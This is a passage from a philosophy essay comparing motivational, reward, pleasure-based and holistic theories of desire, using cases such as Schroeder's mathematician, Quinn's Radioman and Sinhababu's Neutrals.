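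*Defending the motivational theory of desire* (Pineda-Oliva 2021) refines this further. It holds that someone who desires a thing is disposed to do what would probably get it if her relevant beliefs, perceptions and memories were accurate. Mentioning perceptions and memories makes it easier to say that a dog can want a bone. Una satisfies all the versions that mention belief, and so does Greta, who pursues tea without any feelings about it.

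Schroeder argues that motivation isn't essential to desire. He imagines an ancient Greek mathematician who wants pi to be rational (one whole number divided by another). Pi isn't rational and nobody could make it rational, so it is hard to see how the mathematician could be disposed to bring this about. Yet he gets excited or frustrated as his beliefs about pi change, and it seems right to say that he wants it to be rational.

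Sinhababu agrees that the mathematician has this desire, but thinks its link to action is conditional. If the mathematician believed that some action would make pi rational, he would do it. For example, if a priest convinced him that sacrificing an ox would work, he would go and find an ox.

In Schroeder's other example, a man wants a committee to decide in his favour without any intervention from him. If he does anything to help, he makes it impossible to get what he wants, so he would have to be drastically irrational to act on the desire. Sinhababu doesn't see why this is a problem. The account predicts that a man confused enough to think he could secure an unaided decision by lobbying would lobby, and that a rational man wouldn't.

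He thinks the example instead causes trouble for the claim that a link to action is enough for desire. A rational man will never believe that he can do something to make the committee execute him without his intervention. So it is trivially true that he acts whenever he believes this, and by that claim he would count as wanting the committee to execute him. Someone could reply that he wouldn't act even if he were mad enough to believe it. But then what he wants now would depend on what he would do if he were mad, which is hard to know.

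The encyclopedia mentions two more defenses of action-based accounts. One is that the mathematician only wishes that pi were rational, and that wishes aren't desires. The other, which it credits to Wall (2009), is that people with such desires really are disposed to act on them, but that reasonable people are unlikely to do so. The difficulty with the second defense is that the mathematician's excitement and frustration already convince us that he wants pi to be rational, so we don't seem to need to know how he is disposed to act.

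### When people get what they want

Pineda-Oliva defends his own account mainly by pointing out that desires normally end once they are satisfied. Someone who wants to talk to her boss about a raise, for example, normally stops wanting to once she has done so. This is easy to explain if her desire was a disposition to bring the conversation about, but harder if her desire consisted in the conversation seeming good to her, as some philosophers think, because the conversation may still seem good afterwards.

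The reward theory, which he doesn't discuss here, faces the same difficulty. If a desire is a stable connection in the reward system, it should persist after it is satisfied. Sinhababu reports that Schroeder accepts this. We don't usually say that happy Harvard students desire to have got into Harvard, but we can say that they care about having got in and want to be there. Sinhababu finds this convincing, since people who have what they want still feel displeasure when they imagine losing it.

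Pineda-Oliva would treat at least some of these cases differently. He thinks a long-lasting desire, such as the desire for a long and healthy life, is one a person hasn't finished satisfying. He also distinguishes wanting some chocolate from loving it. A person who has just eaten enough chocolate no longer wants any, but she still loves it, and that love will produce a new desire another day.

If he is right, the reward theory may be a theory of likings mislabeled as desires. Each of Nora's desires for tea could be a disposition to get some, and her reward system could explain why she keeps forming them. Una could have the same kind of desire for another reason, such as an inborn mechanism that makes her seek tea when she wakes up each morning.

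### Radioman

Quinn's Radioman is a problem for the view that a disposition to act is enough for desire. Quinn imagines being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees turned off. He doesn't do it to hear anything. As Pober describes the case, Radioman gets no pleasure from turning on radios and can't say why he wants to. Quinn doubts that this state gives him a reason to turn them on, and those who use the case against action-based accounts conclude that the state isn't a desire.

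Pineda-Oliva thinks that Radioman's disposition to turn on radios is a desire. In his view, Radioman puzzles us because he turns on radios for its own sake, and we expect people to have a further purpose. But people sometimes act without one. Someone may follow a bird's flight just because she wants to, without hoping to learn how birds use their wings. Her desire explains what she is doing, and Pineda-Oliva thinks that Radioman's disposition explains his behaviour in the same way.

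To support this, Pineda-Oliva changes the story so that a demon gives someone a disposition to be in noisy places. In a quiet room, this person turns on a radio, opens the windows to let in traffic noise, or sings loudly. Pineda-Oliva expects us to agree that this person wants noise.

This seems right, but the new story changes more than the purpose of the behaviour. The man who seeks noise also adapts to his circumstances, which Radioman may not do. Pineda-Oliva himself holds that a habit, unlike a desire, is a fixed response to a particular kind of stimulus. He gives the example of his own pacing when he answers the phone. Radioman's response to a silent radio seems very similar.

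To know whether Radioman has a desire, we would have to know what he does when the radio is on a high shelf or has no batteries. If he fetches a ladder or goes to the shop, it is natural to say that he wants the radio on. If he just walks past, he is more like Hob, and by Pineda-Oliva's own standard he has a habit.

Graham Oddie, who thinks that desires involve appearances of the good, adds that Radioman might tell us he detests turning on radios. Pineda-Oliva compares Radioman to a drug addict who says she detests taking drugs while taking them. He thinks she wants the drug and also wants not to want it. But addicts usually crave their drug, and Quinn doesn't give Radioman any craving. Someone who thinks the craving makes the addict's state a desire has no reason to say the same about Radioman.

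Arpaly and Schroeder can agree with Quinn, because on their theory a mere disposition to turn on radios isn't a desire. But Pober suggests in a note that a modified case might be a problem for them. Suppose that turning on a radio also produces the right kind of signal in Radioman's reward system, and nothing else. On the reward theory, he now wants to turn on radios. But if we doubted that he wanted to before, because he saw nothing good in it and got nothing out of it, a learning signal that he can't feel shouldn't change our minds. The modified Radioman is a useful addition to the case against the sufficiency claim because, unlike the sunshine creature, he can act, and he even does what the theory says he wants to do.

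### Dispositions to feel

On a pleasure-based account, to want something to be so is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it doesn't. Una therefore wants tea and Greta doesn't. Whether Hob wants tea depends on how he feels about it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson defends such an account for two reasons. He thinks that a mental state can be about something only if it involves consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely connected with desire. He also thinks that a creature could want things without being disposed to act. The Weather Watchers can't move, but they have hopes about the weather, and its changes please or disappoint them. The entry adds that some people with neurological injuries might be in a similar position.

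But Strawson does think that desire is connected to action. According to Sinhababu, Strawson holds that for any desire, there must be beliefs that could combine with it to dispose its owner to act. If a Weather Watcher somehow came to believe that she could part the clouds by waving, she would presumably be disposed to wave. Strawson denies that this means she already has a disposition to act. If it did, he argues, we could also say that his table was set to go for a walk, since it would do so if its particles were rearranged radically enough.

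Sinhababu replies that we can be stricter about which changes count. Giving someone a belief is a reasonable way to find out what she wants, but turning a table into a person isn't a reasonable way to find out what the table wants. He then distinguishes two versions of the Weather Watchers. He agrees that they have desires if they would try to act once they believed they could get what they were hoping for, but he thinks they have none if even this belief wouldn't move them.

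A strict pleasure theorist would have to disagree about the second version. Suppose a Weather Watcher longs for sunshine, is sure that waving would bring it, and has nothing against waving, but makes no effort to wave. We might wonder whether she wants the sun to come out or only likes it when it does.

The philosopher Michael Smith thinks that some desires involve no feelings. He imagines John, who goes out of his way each morning to buy a newspaper at a stand with mirrors behind the counter. John sincerely denies that he goes there to look at himself, but he would lose interest in the stand if someone took the mirrors away. Smith concludes that John wants to see his reflection without believing that he wants to. He also points out that a father can want his children to do well when he feels nothing about it, and that people write things down without any emotion.

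Sinhababu replies that a desire has to produce feelings only in the right circumstances. If the mirrors disappeared, John might feel a twinge of dissatisfaction and blame it on something else. The father feels his desire when he thinks about what could happen to his children, and someone making a note may be irritated when her pen runs out. In his summary of *Humean Nature*, Sinhababu says that his own aversion to being naked in public makes him feel bad when he vividly imagines it, but he gets dressed in the morning without feeling anything.

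This reply is harder to apply to Schroeder's depressed husband, whose wife's successes now please him only slightly. Sinhababu answers that depression keeps the husband's standing desire from becoming occurrent. On this view, he is rather like forgetful people who tie a string around a finger to bring a desire to mind at the right time.

But the husband isn't forgetting anything when he hears of his wife's promotion. The circumstances are right, and he still feels very little. Sinhababu therefore has to rely on his more cautious claim, that depression weakens desires as they become occurrent, and to apply it even while the person is thinking about what he wants. He also mentions the simpler answer that depressed people don't have desires, which a minority of the people he has in mind accept.

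Depression is also a problem for action-based accounts, because depressed people often can't bring themselves to do what they believe would help. The philosopher Federico Lauria imagines a Romeo whose depression has destroyed his ability to feel motivated, and thinks he could still want Juliet to fare well. Pineda-Oliva doubts that this is conceivable, but says little about why. If Romeo would weep at bad news about Juliet, a pleasure theorist would have good reason to agree with Lauria.

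### Requiring both motivation and pleasure

In his dissertation, Sinhababu keeps his earlier view that desire requires links to both action and pleasure. He specifies that a desire must cause pleasure when its satisfaction comes to seem more likely or when the person vividly imagines getting what she wants, and displeasure in the opposite circumstances. Una's state has both links, but Hob's lacks the link to action because it can't combine with a belief to make him act.

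Sinhababu treats Strawson's Aldebaranians much as he treats the Weather Watchers. The Aldebaranians have beliefs, sensations, and states that move them towards apparent goals, but no emotions. Strawson reports that people disagree about whether these states are desires. According to Sinhababu, Strawson seems to think they are, which would fit badly with a theory based on pleasure alone.

Sinhababu thinks that whether the Aldebaranians have desires depends on why they feel nothing. Perhaps they have no imagination, and their gut-level expectations are always right, so nothing surprises them. If they would feel pleasure and disappointment once they could imagine things or be surprised, they have desires. If they would still feel nothing, he thinks their states are of some other kind.

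His Neutrals are like this second version of the Aldebaranians, except that their behavior is indistinguishable from ours. A Neutral father who sees his baby crawling towards a busy street will rush to stop it, with his attention fixed on the child. He feels no fear as he runs, and no horror later when he imagines what might have happened. Neutrals laugh and cry when we would, but without feeling pleasure or sadness.

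Sinhababu described the Neutrals to many people, some of them philosophers, and asked whether they had desires. The answers varied widely, and many people were torn. He often also asked whether any of the Neutrals' movements were actions, and everyone who answered said yes without seeming conflicted. He takes this difference as evidence that our concept of desire includes more than the power to cause action. Otherwise, he argues, people should have been as sure that the Neutrals had desires as they were that the Neutrals acted.

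This was an informal test, and Sinhababu doesn't report how many people he asked or exactly how he worded the questions. He tentatively concludes that the Neutrals have no desires. Even if a proper survey found the same pattern, that conclusion would follow only if people hesitated because desire requires a link to pleasure. They might instead hesitate because "desire" has two senses, or because it has vague boundaries and the Neutrals fall near one.

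The Neutrals may be another counterexample to the sufficiency claim, although he doesn't use them as one. He says they are exactly like us except for the missing links to pleasure and displeasure, so presumably they learn from reward as we do. The reward theory then implies that they have desires, and so does an action-based account. Reward theorists and action theorists disagree about Una, but both would have to reject his verdict that the Neutrals have no desires.

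Sinhababu's later work doesn't change his view of Una, but it makes the Neutrals more puzzling. In his 2009 article, he lists the links to motivation and pleasure among several facts about human desire, without saying which are essential. In the summary of his 2017 book, he writes that some purely compulsive behaviour isn't intentional action, because the states that drive it have no link to pleasure. Without that emotional investment, he says, "the action isn't one's own at all". On this view, if Radioman is a human being with no such investment in radios, he isn't acting intentionally when he turns one on.

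The same reasoning seems to imply that the Neutral father isn't acting intentionally when he runs to save his baby. Yet everyone Sinhababu had asked thought Neutrals act. He could avoid the conflict by applying the claim only to human beings, as he does with the rest of his later theory. But if a Neutral can perform an action of his own without any feeling, we need to know why a human being couldn't. One possible answer is that the compulsive person has other aims and feelings that don't influence his behaviour, while the Neutral father's rescue fits everything else he is trying to do.

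### Having enough of the usual features

Some philosophers think no single feature is essential to desire. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls holistic theories, a creature wants something if it has enough of the features that usually go with wanting it. These include being disposed to act to get the thing, taking pleasure in it, believing it is good, and attending to reasons for having it. The list could be much longer, since creatures also tend to want what they need to survive, and information about what they want tends to catch their attention.

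Una does well by this standard. She acts to get tea and rejoices when she succeeds. Her experience is otherwise much like ours, so tea presumably also occupies her thoughts and seems good to her. Learning from reward is not among the eight features that the encyclopedia lists, and if we added it, Una would lack one feature out of nine. A holistic theorist could still deny that she wants tea by giving learning more weight than all the other features together, but that would bring back the claim that learning from reward is necessary for desire.

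A holistic theory also explains people's reactions to the Neutrals quite well. The Neutrals pursue things and pay attention to them but take no pleasure in them, so they have some of the usual features of desire and lack an important one. They are a borderline case, and we should expect people to be unsure about them. On this theory, a desire's strength doesn't depend on any single effect, which can also explain why the depressed husband's desire seems as strong as ever though it gives him less pleasure.

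Holistic theories differ most clearly from Sinhababu's account when the missing feature is attention. He imagines the Absent-Minded, who pursue their aims while thinking about something else. Sinhababu counts them as having desires, and a holistic theorist can agree. But for him, losing the usual link with attention does not affect whether a state is a desire, while a state that loses the link with pleasure is no longer one. For a holistic theorist, each loss weakens the case for calling the state a desire, and there may be no exact point at which the case fails. Many ordinary words, such as "bald", also lack an exact cutoff, which is a reply to anyone who finds this view evasive.

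Holistic theorists disagree about what has to have the features. For functionalists such as David Lewis, a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the right causal roles, and Una's conative state towards tea plays most of them. For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson, a creature has desires if its behaviour as a whole makes it reasonable to interpret it as having them. An interpreter could credit Una with wanting tea without knowing how she learns. It would be useless for her to say that Hob wanted tea, because she would then expect him to ring the bell, given what he believed about it, and he never would.
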